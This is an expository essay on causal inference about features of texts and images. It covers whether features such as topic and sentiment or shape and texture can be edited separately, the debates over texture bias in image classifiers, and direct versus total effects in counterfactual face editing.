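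The wording of both requirements needs correcting. If "for some x" is read literally, a rule that calls every review favourable violates the assumption, since it is correct for some reviews. The later paper has "for all x" instead, which is too weak to guarantee overlap. Cat and animal would satisfy it, because knowing that a review mentions an animal doesn't determine whether it mentions a cat. But overlap fails for this pair, because no review without animals mentions a cat. The proof of overlap requires that no single value of the confounding features determines the feature under study.

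The requirement that sentiment not alter the topic has the opposite problem, because r can be any function of the text. Suppose r records whether a review's sentiment is the usual one for its topic. Then sentiment and r together determine the topic. For example, a favourable review is about a comedy if its sentiment is usual and a horror film if it is not. Topic and sentiment, like any other pair of features with two values each, would therefore count as inseparable even in the collection that contains all four combinations. The proof about the support uses only one choice of r, the confounding features themselves. If the assumption allows only that choice, the requirement holds exactly when every combination of values occurs in some text.

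Imai and Nakamura give an example of inseparable features that someone might want to count as separable. The features are whether a sentence contains "Mr." and whether it contains a male pronoun. Their four sentences include all four combinations, from "Mr. Lee met with the team" to "Mrs. Li met him". They still count the features as inseparable, because an editor who changes "Mrs. Park loves her children" to "Mr. Park" must also change "her" to "his". The editor could keep "her", since "Mr. Park loves her children" is grammatical, but the sentence would then be about someone else's children.

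Whether two features are separable can depend on what else the edit has to preserve, as Nakamura and Imai (2026) conclude in *GenAI Powered Dynamic Causal Inference with Unstructured Data*. They write that defining a treatment requires specifying which aspects of the text the intervention changes and which it holds fixed. For example, a writer can add an argument about American commitments to a text about the Hong Kong protests without changing unrelated wording, but changing the text's ideological orientation necessarily changes its rhetoric, framing and content too.

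They recommend counting such unavoidable changes as part of the treatment. An editor may then add a cat to a review that mentions no animals, and the result measures the combined effect of adding a cat and adding an animal. That effect is legitimate to measure, but it can't show whether a classifier responds to cats specifically or to animals in general.

### Texts in the data and texts that could be written

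The three collections give different results depending on what one counts as a possible text.

| Collection | Does every combination occur in the data? | Could someone write every combination? |
|---|---|---|
| Topic and sentiment, 480/20/20/480 | Yes | Yes |
| Topic and sentiment, 500/0/0/500 | No | Yes |
| Cat and animal | No | No |

Imai and Nakamura's formal definitions don't quite match either column. For them 𝒳 is the support of the texts that respondents receive, so it depends on the process that produces those texts. Informally, they say that researchers must be able to imagine biographies with and without a military background but with the same confounding features, which is closer to asking what someone could write.

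Estimating an effect from existing texts requires the combinations to occur in those texts, preferably more than a handful of times, while an editor only needs to be able to write the missing ones. If the assumption is a claim about the data, it wrongly implies that nobody can change the sentiment alone in the 500/0/0/500 collection. Reading it as a claim about what people could write correctly allows the edit, but doesn't ensure that the existing reviews contain enough information to estimate anything.

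Researchers can fill empty cells by having a language model write the texts, and Imai and Nakamura's experimental design relies on language models. They warn that this doesn't automatically remove confounding. The model has learned which traits tend to appear together in ordinary writing, so asking it for a politician with military experience may also change the politician's education or family.

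They check for overlap by estimating each text's *propensity score*, the probability that a text with its confounding features has the feature under study. The probability that a review is favourable given its topic is 0.04 or 0.96 in the 480/20/20/480 collection and 0 or 1 in the 500/0/0/500 collection. The probability that a review mentions a cat is 0 if it mentions no animal and 0.4 if it does. A score of exactly 0 shows that a combination is missing, but judging whether somebody could write it requires knowing what the words mean.

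Imai and Nakamura also suggest a more direct test of separability. A person or a language model alters only the feature under study, new respondents read the altered texts, and the researchers check whether the estimated effect matches the one from the original texts. A close match would be good evidence for separability, but the test requires a second round of data collection.

Estimates of a feature's effect can be biased when the feature is hard to separate from a confounder. Imai and Nakamura had Llama 3, a language model from Meta, write 4,000 biographies of invented politicians, and generated the readers' ratings from a formula so that the true effect, which lay between 10 and 20, was known. When the feature under study was military background, their method's average error was −0.33, and 94% of its 95% confidence intervals contained the true effect. They then used two topics that share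 typical words, such as "college", "senator" and "elected", as the feature under study and a confounder. The average error rose to 3.23, and none of the 200 intervals contained the true effect. Comparing the average ratings without any adjustment gave a smaller error, 2.20.

Researchers can also destroy overlap by adjusting for too much. The full text of a biography determines whether it mentions military service, so that feature cannot vary if they hold the full text fixed. Imai and Nakamura therefore adjust for a summary of the text that a neural network learns by predicting readers' responses. This summary can omit details that only reveal the feature under study. From 5,291 ratings of real biographies on a scale from 0 to 100, they estimate that a military background adds 4.9 points. Two earlier methods, which train their summaries to predict both the responses and the feature, gave estimates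 of −4.3 and 45.7. Their estimated propensity scores were all below 0.01 or above 0.99.

### Night scenes and violence in protest photographs

Imai and Nakamura also apply their method to photographs of protests. Two annotators had labeled each of 9,316 photographs as a night scene or not, and a third settled disagreements. Other people had picked the more violent photograph from pairs, and a statistical model turned their choices into a violence score between 0 and 1 for each photograph. The correlation between night scenes and perceived violence is 0.213.

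Photographs taken at night are more likely to show fire, smoke, police and confrontations. These features are separable from darkness, since protesters also light fires during the day. Imai and Nakamura reason that a night photograph could be turned into a day photograph without changing the violence in it, so the effect of night itself should be small. The effect need not be zero, because a dark street may look more menacing.

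The researchers had two versions of the image generator Stable Diffusion reproduce each photograph and recorded the generator's internal representation of it. This representation has 16,384 numbers, compared with 786,432 for the pixels. A neural network then condensed it into a summary that predicts perceived violence. Adjusting for this summary when comparing night and day photographs reduced the estimated effect of night by more than half. The two versions of Stable Diffusion gave similar estimates, while applying the same procedure directly to the pixels gave a much larger estimate.

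The drop is in the direction they expected, and it shows how misleading the raw comparison probably is. It is weaker evidence that the remaining effect is due to darkness, because nobody knows the true effect in these photographs and some confounding may be left. Imai and Nakamura analysed ratings of the original photographs. The direct check would be to turn some night scenes into day scenes and have new people rate them. That requires deciding what belongs to "night". For example, the orange glow of a fire on people's faces is much more visible in the dark. If the glow is part of what makes a scene a night scene, adjusting for it removes some of the effect they want to measure.

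### Features made up of other features

For social categories, it is much harder to say what belongs to the feature. *Modeling Discrimination with Causal Abstraction* (2025) describes a common test of whether race caused someone's treatment, which is to ask how others would have treated that person if nothing but their race had been different. Hu and Kohler-Hausmann (2020), in *What's Sex Got to Do With Fair Machine Learning?*, think this kind of question rests on a mistake about what race and sex are.

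One example is a study of graduate admissions at Berkeley in the 1970s. The university admitted 44% of the men who applied and 35% of the women, but the gap vanished within departments, because women applied more often to the competitive ones. Pearl's causal diagram has a direct arrow from sex to admission and a second path through the choice of department. To isolate the direct effect, one changes the applicant's sex while holding the department fixed.

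Hu and Kohler-Hausmann object that this calculation assumes *modularity*, meaning that someone could alter one arrow in the diagram and leave everything else as it was. Sex would then have to exist apart from its links to departments and careers, and keep its meaning without them. They think that such links, for example that people regard mathematics as a male subject, partly *constitute* sex as a social category, much as two hydrogen atoms and an oxygen atom constitute a water molecule. If someone removes one hydrogen atom, the result is a hydroxide ion, and it would be a mistake to attribute its behaviour to water.

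Hu and Kohler-Hausmann make the same point about religion. Suppose a diagram says that being Catholic causes people to attend Sunday Mass. Modularity implies that all Catholics could switch to Saturday services at a synagogue while "Catholic" kept its current meaning and all its other effects. They find this absurd because Sunday Mass is part of what Catholicism is.

However, they grant that individuals can differ from the category. Some Catholics never go to Mass, and a job application can easily say that a candidate is one of them. An editor can therefore write an application for every combination of "Catholic" and "attends Mass", which nobody can do for "cat" and "animal". The argument challenges the step from "this employer responded to the word 'Catholic' in an application that didn't mention Mass" to "this is the effect of being Catholic, apart from Mass", not the possibility of the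 edit. The objection has little force for someone who only wants to know how a particular classifier responds to the word, but it is much stronger against general claims about religion, sex or race.

One approach is to change a named component and claim no more than that. Weinberger (2023), in *Signal Manipulation and the Causal Analysis of Racial Discrimination*, attributes this approach to Sen and Wasow, who describe race as a "bundle of sticks" from which each study can pick one. The edit is then well defined, since it is much clearer whether an applicant attends Mass than what it is to be Catholic. Weinberger objects that the approach doesn't explain why a particular stick matters. For example, Bertrand and Mullainathan sent employers fictional résumés with stereotypically black or white names in order to signal race, not because they were interested in names as such.

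Weinberger therefore proposes to change a *signal* of the category. The experimenter gives the signal the value it would have if the applicant belonged to the other group, and leaves the rest of the résumé unchanged. The applicant's race doesn't need to change. Weinberger compares this to testing whether buyers pay more for authentic paintings. An experimenter can't turn a forgery into an original, but can list an original as a forgery and see what people offer. The method works only if the signal is reliable outside the experiment and doesn't convey much else. Bertrand and Mullainathan rejected names such as Maurice and Jerome because the people they surveyed didn't perceive them as African-American, even though the names were disproportionately African-American on birth certificates.

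I think this is the best reply for anyone who edits texts, although it doesn't remove every choice about what to hold fixed.

 

Weinberger discusses a case in which an employer fires a man for being married to a man. He would have kept his job if he had been a woman married to a man, which suggests discrimination by sex, but he would still have lost it if he had been a woman married to a woman, which suggests discrimination by sexual orientation. The employee's sex, the spouse's sex and whether the two match are three features, any two of which determine the third, so nobody can change the employee's sex and hold both of the others fixed. Weinberger accepts that the choice of which one to hold fixed depends on what the category of sex includes and why the law protects it, and that facts about the individual can't settle it.

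*What is perceived when race is perceived and why it matters* raises a similar objection to experiments on perceived race. It accepts that researchers can test for discrimination, but argues that every such test presupposes theories of what race is and what fair treatment would be. Weinberger largely agrees that whether something counts as a signal of race depends on sociological and normative questions.

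## Do images that combine one object's shape with another's texture isolate either feature?

An object's shape and its texture look much easier to separate than a person's sex and the links that give it meaning. An illustrator can draw a cat with an elephant's skin. Since 2018, researchers have used such images to test which feature a classifier or a person responds to.

Geirhos, Rubisch and colleagues (2018), in *ImageNet-trained CNNs are biased towards texture*, tested whether convolutional neural networks, the standard image classifiers of the time, recognise objects mainly by their shape or by their surface texture, such as fur. Many people thought that these networks combine edges into parts and parts into whole shapes. Shape and texture usually occur together in ordinary photographs, so Geirhos and colleagues first removed the texture by turning photographs into black silhouettes and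 line drawings. The networks did much worse than people on these images, but they had been trained on ImageNet, a large collection of photographs in 1,000 categories, so they may have failed only because silhouettes and drawings were unfamiliar.

The researchers therefore made *cue-conflict images*, which look more like photographs but combine the shape of one category with the texture of another. They used style transfer, in which a program adjusts an image until it resembles two others in different respects, as measured by a separate, already trained network. At each position in the image, the network's internal responses must resemble its responses to one photograph, such as a photograph of a cat. Across the whole image, the same kinds of response must also occur together about as often as they do for a second photograph, such as one of elephant skin, regardless of where they occur.

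They combined 160 photographs of objects with 48 of textures, from 16 categories such as cat, elephant, bottle and clock. This gave 1,280 images, five for each pairing of a shape category with a texture category, and they left the 80 images without a conflict out of the analysis. People saw each image for a fifth of a second and then clicked on one of 16 icons. For people and networks alike, the score was

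shape bias = (answers naming the shape) / (answers naming the shape + answers naming the texture).

People had a shape bias of 95.9%. The four networks scored between 17% and 43%, and ResNet-50, a widely used network, scored 22%. Geirhos and colleagues concluded that people recognise objects by shape and that networks trained on ImageNet rely mainly on texture. They also trained a ResNet-50 on a version of ImageNet in which every photograph had the style of a randomly chosen painting. Its shape bias was 81%, so they attributed the texture bias to the training data rather than the network's design.

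This conclusion was about networks from 2018. *Shape-based Figure-Ground Organization in Vision Transformers* (2026) reports that several recent vision transformers, a newer kind of network, can still tell objects from their background when the textures are random.

Cue-conflict images show whether shape or texture better predicts a classifier's answers. They isolate texture only if giving a photographed cat the texture of elephant skin, for example, changes nothing else that the network uses. A control experiment by Geirhos and colleagues gave an early reason to doubt this. When they made the images by cutting silhouettes out of texture photographs instead, the networks' texture bias was less pronounced. They found these results harder to interpret because the images lacked a clear-cut distinction between shape and texture.

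### What comes along with the texture

Burgert, Stoll and colleagues (2025), in *ImageNet-trained CNNs are not biased towards texture*, make three objections to the experiment.

1. The texture brings other features with it, including colour, contours and parts of silhouettes. One of their examples is a boat with the texture of chairs.
2. Style transfer puts the texture in the background as well as on the object. A network that adds up evidence from all over the image therefore gets more evidence for the texture category.
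3. The icons that people clicked on show the outlines of objects, which may have nudged them towards shape.

If the boat contains pieces of chairs, the answer "chair" may be a response to the shape of those pieces. The edit then violates Woodward's requirement that it affect the output only through the intended feature. The extra texture in the background doesn't make the image any less of a test of texture, but the test then compares a lot of texture with a little shape. The icons matter only for the human results. Geirhos and colleagues told a separate group to ignore shape and choose the texture category, and this group still mostly chose the shape. That doesn't answer the objection, since this group saw the same icons.

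Kim, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *On the Reliability of Cue Conflict and Beyond*, tested whether cue-conflict images separate shape from texture. For each category, they compared networks' accuracy on these images with their accuracy on silhouettes and line drawings. If the features were separate, accuracy at naming the shape should correlate with accuracy on both kinds of drawing, and accuracy at naming the texture with neither. Instead, shape accuracy correlated mainly with accuracy on line drawings, and texture accuracy also correlated with accuracy on the drawings. This evidence is indirect, because some categories may be easier than others in every format.

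In a more direct test of whether people can recognise the two features, 22 people were asked to name both the shape and the texture in cue-conflict images. They named the shape correctly 78% of the time and the texture 42% of the time. Agreement among them, on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect, was 0.73 for shape and 0.29 for texture. Some of the human shape bias may therefore arise because people couldn't recognise the textures.

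A network trained on ImageNet gives a score to each of 1,000 labels, but the usual procedure considers only the labels that belong to the 16 categories. If "rabbit" scores highest and "cat" comes next, the procedure counts the answer as "cat". When Kim and colleagues allowed all the labels, convolutional networks named the shape in 4% of cases on average and the texture in 21%. About three quarters of their answers matched neither, and the shape-bias score ignores these. However, the choice of labels hardly changes ResNet-50's score, which is 22% with the usual procedure and just under 20% with all the labels.

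Kim and colleagues also object to measuring shape bias as a ratio. A network that names the shape in 8% of images and the texture in 2% has a shape bias of 80%, and so does one that names the shape in 80% and the texture in 20%. The score also rises if a network gets worse at recognising textures without getting better at recognising shapes.

### Removing a feature instead of replacing it

Burgert and colleagues distinguish the feature that determines a perceiver's answer when two features conflict from the features that the perceiver relies on to recognise ordinary images. They measure reliance by *suppression*, which means removing as much of one feature as they can and measuring the remaining accuracy. To suppress shape, they cut the image into a grid and shuffle the pieces. A 3×3 grid is meant to destroy global shape, such as the outline of a dog, and a 6×6 grid is meant to destroy local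 shape too, such as the dog's ear. To suppress texture, they use a bilateral filter, which smooths surfaces but is meant to preserve strong edges. To suppress colour, they convert the image to greyscale.

They checked these edits by measuring how much of each feature remained. Their texture score averages two measures of fine local variation, and their shape score averages two measures of how well the edges match those of the original. The unedited image scores 1 on both.

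| Edit | Texture left | Shape left |
|---|---|---|
| Bilateral filter | 0.52 | 0.80 |
| Gaussian blur | 0.35 | 0.66 |
| Shuffling a 6×6 grid | 1.00 | 0.18 |
| Rotating the pieces of a 6×6 grid | 1.00 | 0.29 |

By these scores, the bilateral filter removes about half of the texture but also a fifth of the shape. Burgert and colleagues chose it because the alternatives gave a worse trade-off between removing texture and keeping shape, and they acknowledge that suppression reduces features without eliminating them.

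They then tested 20 people and 12 networks on 800 ImageNet photographs. People chose from written category names this time, and no one saw two versions of the same photograph. The table shows what percentage of their original accuracy people and four of the networks kept.

| | Global shape suppressed | Local shape suppressed | Texture suppressed | Colour suppressed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| People | 97 | 76 | 98 | 100 |
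| ResNet-50, basic training | 83 | 28 | 80 | 92 |
| ResNet-50, modern training | 94 | 62 | 87 | 95 |
| ConvNeXt, a newer convolutional network | 94 | 61 | 91 | 96 |
| CLIP, a transformer trained on images with captions | 96 | 76 | 95 | 98 |

Burgert and colleagues conclude that convolutional networks rely mostly on local shape, and that this may have looked like a texture bias in the original experiment. The difference between the two versions of ResNet-50 indicates that this reliance depends heavily on training. Still, ResNet-50 with basic training lost 20% of its accuracy when texture was suppressed, while people lost 2%. This fits the older claim that networks depend on texture more than people do, although people coped better with every kind of suppression.

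Kim and colleagues also replaced the cue-conflict images with REFINED-BIAS, a set of 6,000 images that each show only one of the two features. For shape, a program finds the object, blurs its interior and draws the remaining contours in white on black. For texture, it cuts patches from inside the object and rearranges them. The shape images come from ten categories that people recognise mainly by their form, such as hourglasses, and the texture images from ten that people recognise by their surface, such as strawberries. Agreement among human raters rose to 0.98 for shape and 0.80 for texture. Convolutional networks named the right category for 46% of the shape images and 63% of the texture images when they could choose from all labels.

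They score each feature separately by averaging 1/r over the images, where r is the rank the network gives the correct label among all its labels. An image counts as 1 if the correct label ranks first, 1/2 if it ranks second, and 0.01 if it ranks hundredth. ResNet-50 scores 0.56 for shape and 0.57 for texture, so the strong texture bias disappears.

Measuring shape and texture separately gives information that the ratio between them doesn't. Adversarial training teaches a network to withstand tiny image changes designed to fool it. One of the networks trained most heavily this way had a shape bias of 74% on the cue-conflict images, compared with 22% for an ordinary ResNet-50. But on REFINED-BIAS, it scored lower than the ResNet-50 on both shape, at 0.43, and texture.

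These images are good for testing whether a network can recognise an isolated outline or surface. They are less suited to comparing the two features, because the shape images show different categories from the texture images. A network that is better at recognising hourglasses than strawberries will seem more sensitive to shape. The choice of categories also affects the results. Kim and colleagues support their benchmark by showing that four training methods expected to increase reliance on shape do so on their images. None of the four had a significant effect when they used categories with less distinctive shapes or textures. A white outline on black also lacks the object's colour and background as well as its texture, so a network may fail to recognise it because such drawings are unfamiliar.

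### Is suppression an edit to a single feature?

Shuffling the pieces of a photograph destroys shape, but it also creates new edges where the pieces meet. Jiang, Luo and colleagues (2026), in *Revisiting Shape and Texture Reliance with Category-Separability-Calibrated Suppression*, point out that it also mixes the object with its background. The perfect texture score for shuffling doesn't rule out such side effects, because Burgert and colleagues' formulas cap the score at 1. An image that gained fine variation from the new edges would score the same as one that gained none.

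Burgert and colleagues did test the effect of the new edges that shuffling creates. They shuffled an image, took the thin lines along the borders between its pieces, and laid them over the original. With an 8×8 grid, the basic ResNet-50 kept 54% of its accuracy with the lines alone and 7% after shuffling. They correctly conclude that the edges alone don't explain the loss, but the lines reduced this network's accuracy about half as much as shuffling did. For the ResNet-50 with modern training, the lines reduced accuracy by 45 percentage points and shuffling by 66. For ConvNeXtV2, an updated ConvNeXt, the lines reduced it by only 9 points and shuffling by 65. The lines also interrupt some of the object's own contours, so these figures may exaggerate the effect of the new edges.

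Under Chalupka and colleagues' definition, an edit may change anything the perceiver doesn't respond to. The lines have fairly little effect on ConvNeXtV2 but a larger one on ResNet-50, so shuffling is closer to a single-feature edit for ConvNeXtV2, even though the images are the same.

The edits also differ in strength. The bilateral filter leaves about half of the texture by Burgert and colleagues' measure, and shuffling leaves less than a fifth of the shape. A network that relied equally on both features could lose more accuracy from shuffling just because shuffling removes more. Half of the texture also isn't directly comparable to half of the shape, because the scores measure different things. Jiang and colleagues show that moving a whole image sideways by five pixels greatly reduces its shape scores, although the object is just as recognisable.

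They propose to match the edits by how much information about the object's category each one removes. They describe each image by a fixed set of measurements of its patterns at several scales. From these they calculate J, the variation between categories divided by the variation within them, and define the damage done by an edit as

1 − J(edited images) / J(original images).

Jiang and colleagues suppressed texture with Gaussian blur and suppressed shape by smoothly warping the image instead of shuffling it. When blur and warping damaged the images equally, all five convolutional networks they tested lost more accuracy from blur. They take this as evidence that these networks rely more on texture than on shape, the opposite of Burgert and colleagues' conclusion.

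The result may have reversed for a reason other than the matching. Jiang and colleagues also report accuracies for one fixed strength of each edit, before any matching, and four of the five networks already did worse under blur than under warping. Their ConvNeXt kept 64% of its accuracy after blur and 75% after warping, whereas Burgert and colleagues' ConvNeXt kept 91% after the bilateral filter and 61% after shuffling. The two groups may have used different sizes of network, but the main difference seems to be the choice of edits. Blur and the bilateral filter are both meant to remove texture, and warping and shuffling are both meant to remove shape, but edits with the same aim don't have the same effect. The matching also depends on the measurements that go into J, and a network may use information that these measurements miss.

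### Where local shape ends and texture begins

Part of the disagreement is about words. The three groups that study both features define them differently.

| | Shape | Texture |
|---|---|---|
| Geirhos and colleagues | The contours that describe an object's three-dimensional form, including those inside its outline | A region whose statistics are the same throughout |
| Burgert and colleagues | Spatial arrangement and contours, both of the whole object and of its parts | Repetitive patterns, fine surface detail and rapid local variation |
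| Kim and colleagues | Geometric structure that does not repeat, both of the whole object and of its parts | A pattern that repeats within patches of various sizes |

To represent the texture of man-made objects, Geirhos and colleagues used photographs of many such objects side by side. If a network answers "bottle" when shown a cat with the texture of a wall of bottles, they count this as a response to texture, because they consider many bottles next to each other a texture, though not a single bottle. Burgert and colleagues would say that the network may have recognised the local shape of a bottle. By Kim and colleagues' standard, the image itself is faulty, because a patch smaller than a bottle doesn't contain the repeating pattern.

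Shuffling raises the same problem. In its shuffling test, *The Shape of Events* (2026) counts the contents of each piece as local texture and only structure that spans several pieces as shape. On that reading, the basic ResNet-50's 83% after 3×3 shuffling shows how well a network can perform using texture. Geirhos and colleagues had likewise cited networks' success with scrambled images as support for the texture hypothesis. Burgert and colleagues instead conclude from the same 83% that the network doesn't depend much on global shape, and from the fall to 28% with smaller pieces that it depends on local shape.

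The pieces are about 75 pixels wide in the 3×3 grid and about 37 in the 6×6 grid, so the basic ResNet-50 seems to need details that survive in the larger pieces but often not in the smaller ones. The losses from blur also fit a reliance on small details, since blur weakens fine contours as well as surface patterns. Whether these networks are "biased towards texture" depends partly on whether such details count as texture or local shape. Under either definition, the network can recognize objects without most of their outline, and people recognize objects from small pieces much better than it does.

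Burgert and colleagues' definitions of shape and texture overlap, so the two are only partly separable. A cat's whiskers count as shape because they are contours of a part, and as texture because they are rapid local variation, so no edit can remove all of the texture and leave all of the shape.

One way around the problem is to name the feature after something the edit changes exactly. *Visual Anagrams Reveal Hidden Differences in Holistic Shape Processing Across Vision Models* (Doshi, Konkle and colleagues, 2025) uses an image generator to make pictures from 16 square pieces that show, for example, a wolf in one arrangement and an elephant in another. Both pictures contain the same pieces, so the details inside the pieces, whatever they are called, can't explain why a network labels the pictures differently. Only the arrangement and the joins between the pieces differ. The joins alone don't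 seem to identify the object, because networks that see only small neighbourhoods, including those across the joins, score near chance.

A network gets a pair right if it recognises both objects. Two transformers had the same design and nearly equal accuracy on ImageNet, but the one trained on labelled photographs got 24% of the pairs right, while the one trained on images paired with text got 78%. The test is limited because the arrangement of 16 pieces is a narrower feature than shape, and because the pictures are generated paintings rather than photographs.

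### Can imperfect images still rank models?

Researchers often want to know only which of two models depends more on shape, and for that the images don't have to isolate shape as cleanly. If the side effects of an edit changed every model's score by the same amount, the scores would be wrong but the models would still be in the right order. Cue-conflict images are still used for such comparisons. For example, *Language Guidance for Supervised Vision Training* (2026) applies them to networks trained with and without language guidance, and finds that guidance shifts the answers from texture towards shape.

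This defence has some support. Across 86 models, Doshi and colleagues found a correlation of 0.64 between the shape-bias score and the share of anagram pairs that a model passes. The two tests use very different images, so the agreement is unlikely to come from a shared flaw. But either score accounts for only about 41% of the variation in the other, so the two tests could easily rank a particular pair of models differently.

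The defence is weakest for models whose training targets the images' peculiarities. Doshi and colleagues found that training on stylised images greatly increases the shape-bias score but improves performance on the anagrams little or not at all. Wen, Li and colleagues (2023), in *Does resistance to style-transfer equal Global Shape Bias?*, found something similar with an odd-one-out test. Each trial shows a photograph and two scrambled versions that keep its local patterns but not its overall structure, and the task is to pick the photograph. People were right 85.5% of the time and an ordinary ResNet-50 69.4%. The ResNet-50 that Geirhos and colleagues had trained on stylised images was right only 52.6% of the time, although it had the highest shape bias of the models compared. It had apparently learned to ignore an image's style without learning to use its overall shape.

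## What must be held fixed when one feature causes another?

When one feature causes another, an editor who changes the first has to decide whether to change the second too. Hair goes grey with age, for example, so someone who edits a photograph to make a face look older could also grey the hair. Leaving the hair alone keeps more of the photograph the same, but greying it may better show what the person would look like if they were older. This choice doesn't arise with an object's shape and texture, which share the same pixels, because changing one gives the editor no reason to change the other.

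Pan and Bareinboim (2024), in *Counterfactual Image Editing*, work through this example with an invented collection of faces. In their model, age affects hair colour but not gender. Age and gender are nevertheless correlated, because the collection contains mostly older men and younger women. The probability of grey hair is 0.2 for a young face and 0.4 for an old one, and the probability that the face is a woman's is 0.6 if it is young and 0.4 if it is old. (The paper's printed labels for young and old appear to be reversed, so these figures follow its calculations.)

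Suppose a classifier adds 0.3 to a face's score if the face is old, 0.2 if the hair is grey, and 0.1 if the person is a woman. The average effect of ageing the young faces depends on what else the editor changes.

| What the editor does | Calculation | Average change in score |
|---|---|---|
| Holds hair and gender fixed | 0.3 | 0.30 |
| Lets hair follow age, holds gender fixed | 0.3 + 0.2 × (0.4 − 0.2) | 0.34 |
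| Lets hair and gender follow their correlations with age | 0.3 + 0.2 × (0.4 − 0.2) + 0.1 × (0.4 − 0.6) | 0.32 |

The 0.30 measures how strongly the classifier responds to signs of age other than hair colour. The 0.34 is how much higher it would score the same people, on average, if they were old. The 0.32 is how much higher the old faces in this collection score than the young ones. It is useful for predicting scores, but it does not measure a causal effect of age, because it is partly due to the smaller share of women among the old faces, and ageing does not change a person's sex. If the collection had the same share of women at every age, the difference would be 0.34, even with the same classifier and the same effects of ageing on people.

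A program that learns to edit faces from a collection in which age correlates with gender may learn that correlation too. Pan and Bareinboim show edits in which making a woman look older also makes her look like a man.

The direction of causation matters as well. Grey hair doesn't make anyone older, so an editor who wants to know the effect of grey hair should leave the rest of the face alone. The score then rises by 0.20. In the collection, 75% of the grey-haired faces are old, compared with 53% of the others. An editor who followed every correlation would therefore also make many of the faces older. The score would then rise by 0.26, but this would count some of the effect of age as an effect of grey hair. *Causally Steered Diffusion for Automated Video Counterfactual Generation* (2025) describes a way to avoid this mistake in video editing. If the edit concerns a beard or baldness, the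 instructions to the video generator leave out age and gender, so that it can, for example, give a woman a beard.

No single edited photograph shows the 0.34. For a young person without grey hair, ageing the face raises the score by 0.30 if the hair keeps its colour and by 0.50 if it turns grey. To show it, an editor therefore needs several versions in the right proportions. In Pan and Bareinboim's model, 40% of the young men without grey hair would have it if they were older. However, Pan and Bareinboim also prove that photographs and a causal diagram are not enough to determine such a share.

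They let the user name a *care set*, the features that have to behave as they would under the true causal model. A user who cares only about age and gender would accept edits in which the hair turns grey with any probability. That may be fine for someone who wants a picture of an older man, but the average change for faces without grey hair could be anything from 0.30 to 0.50 with this classifier. A care set for diagnosing a classifier should include every feature the classifier responds to, but the experimenter may not know those features in advance.

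### Direct and total effects

The definitions in *Direct and Indirect Effects* (Pearl, 2013) distinguish the 0.30 from the 0.34. R(age, hair) is the classifier's score, H_young is the hair colour a person has when young, and H_old is the colour they would have if they were old. E is the average over people, and gender stays the same throughout.

- The *total effect* of age is E[R(old, H_old)] − E[R(young, H_young)]. Hair changes as it would if the person were older.
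- The *controlled direct effect* is E[R(old, h)] − E[R(young, h)]. Everyone has the same hair colour h, which the experimenter chooses.
- The *natural direct effect* is E[R(old, H_young)] − E[R(young, H_young)]. Each person keeps the hair colour they had when young.

Both direct effects are 0.30 in the example, because the classifier adds separate contributions from age and hair. Pearl notes that in linear models like this one, the direct effect doesn't depend on the values at which the other variables are held. Those values matter in other models. Suppose the classifier adds a further 0.2 if a face is both old and grey-haired. The controlled direct effect of age is then 0.30 if nobody has grey hair and 0.50 if everybody does. The natural direct effect is 0.34, because a fifth of the young people have grey hair, and the total effect is 0.42. The instruction "hold everything else fixed" is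 therefore incomplete unless it specifies the values.

Pearl illustrates the difference between natural and controlled direct effects with a patient who takes aspirin only when on a certain drug, which works only in combination with aspirin. The drug has no natural direct effect on this patient, because that effect is measured at the aspirin level they would have without the drug, which is zero. It does have a controlled direct effect if a doctor makes the patient take aspirin with or without the drug. Pearl adds that an ordinary randomised trial can't measure the average natural direct effect without further assumptions. Researchers would need to know how much aspirin each treated patient would have taken untreated, which they can't observe. Measuring the effect is much easier with a classifier, because an editor can age a young face, leave its hair as it is, and compare the classifier's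 scores for the two images.

Woodward's conditions for an ideal intervention on age allow the hair to change too, since age has some of its effect through grey hair. But painting wrinkles on a photograph doesn't turn the hair grey, so an editor who wants the total effect of age has to change both.

Whether an editor that changes a person's age should also grey their hair depends on the question. Janzing and colleagues argued that the causal relations among the real features no longer matter once an experimenter sets an algorithm's inputs by hand. This is a good reason to hold the hair fixed when testing which visible features the classifier uses. But if the question is how the classifier would treat people as they got older, the greying of their hair is part of that question, so the argument is a poor reason to hold it fixed.

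Discrimination cases usually concern direct effects. Pearl quotes an American court ruling in which the test is whether the employer would have acted differently if the employee had been of another race, age or sex "and everything else had been the same". If the example's score decided who got a job, the 0.30 would count against the employer under this test, but the extra 0.04 that comes from grey hair would not. An employer who ignored wrinkles and rejected everyone with grey hair would pass. Many people would call that age discrimination. A causal diagram can show how much of the effect goes through the hair, but not whether that part should count as discrimination.

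An editor can also hold only so much fixed. A photograph shows a person's age only through its effects, such as wrinkles, grey hair and bags under the eyes. If the editor held all of these fixed, there would be nothing left to change. Pearl defines a direct effect as one that doesn't go through any other variable *in the model*, so it depends on which variables the model includes. If wrinkles account for 0.20 of the 0.30, adding them to the model and holding them fixed reduces the direct effect of age to 0.10. A claim about the direct effect of age on a classifier therefore means little without a list of what the editor held fixed.

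### Ageing real photographs

Bjøru, Lysnæs-Larsen and colleagues (2025), in *A Framework for Causal Concept-based Model Explanations*, compared the two kinds of edit on photographs of celebrities. They trained a neural network to judge whether the person in a photograph is young, and assumed a causal diagram in which age affects grey hair and glasses. They then used an image generator to produce versions of the photographs in which the people looked older.

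When the generator aged one woman's face without adding grey hair or glasses, the network still classified her as young. It classified her as old when the generator also added grey hair, glasses or both. Ageing her therefore had no effect on the network's answer when hair and glasses were held fixed. When both could change with age, the researchers calculated a probability of 0.121 that the network would classify her as old, which is the probability in their model that she would have grey hair or glasses.

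The choice made little difference on average. Among young people whom the network had correctly classified, ageing changed its answer in 97.2% of cases if hair and glasses changed with age, and in 96.6% if they stayed fixed. The choice mattered more for a second network, which judged attractiveness. Among young women without makeup it had classified as unattractive, adding makeup changed its answer in 41.0% of cases if other features could change in response, and in 35.3% if they stayed fixed. In the assumed diagram, makeup can affect whether the nose looks pointy and the eyebrows look arched.

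These figures are reliable only if the diagram and the generator are. Bjøru and colleagues used a language model to choose the direction of many of the arrows, including one from gender to smiling. They concede that this arrow may not represent a true causal process, but defend it as shorthand for indirect influences. They treated age and gender as independent despite a correlation in the data, which they attribute to how the photographs were selected. They also report that generated images with grey hair were poorer in quality, so the network may sometimes have responded to flaws in the image.

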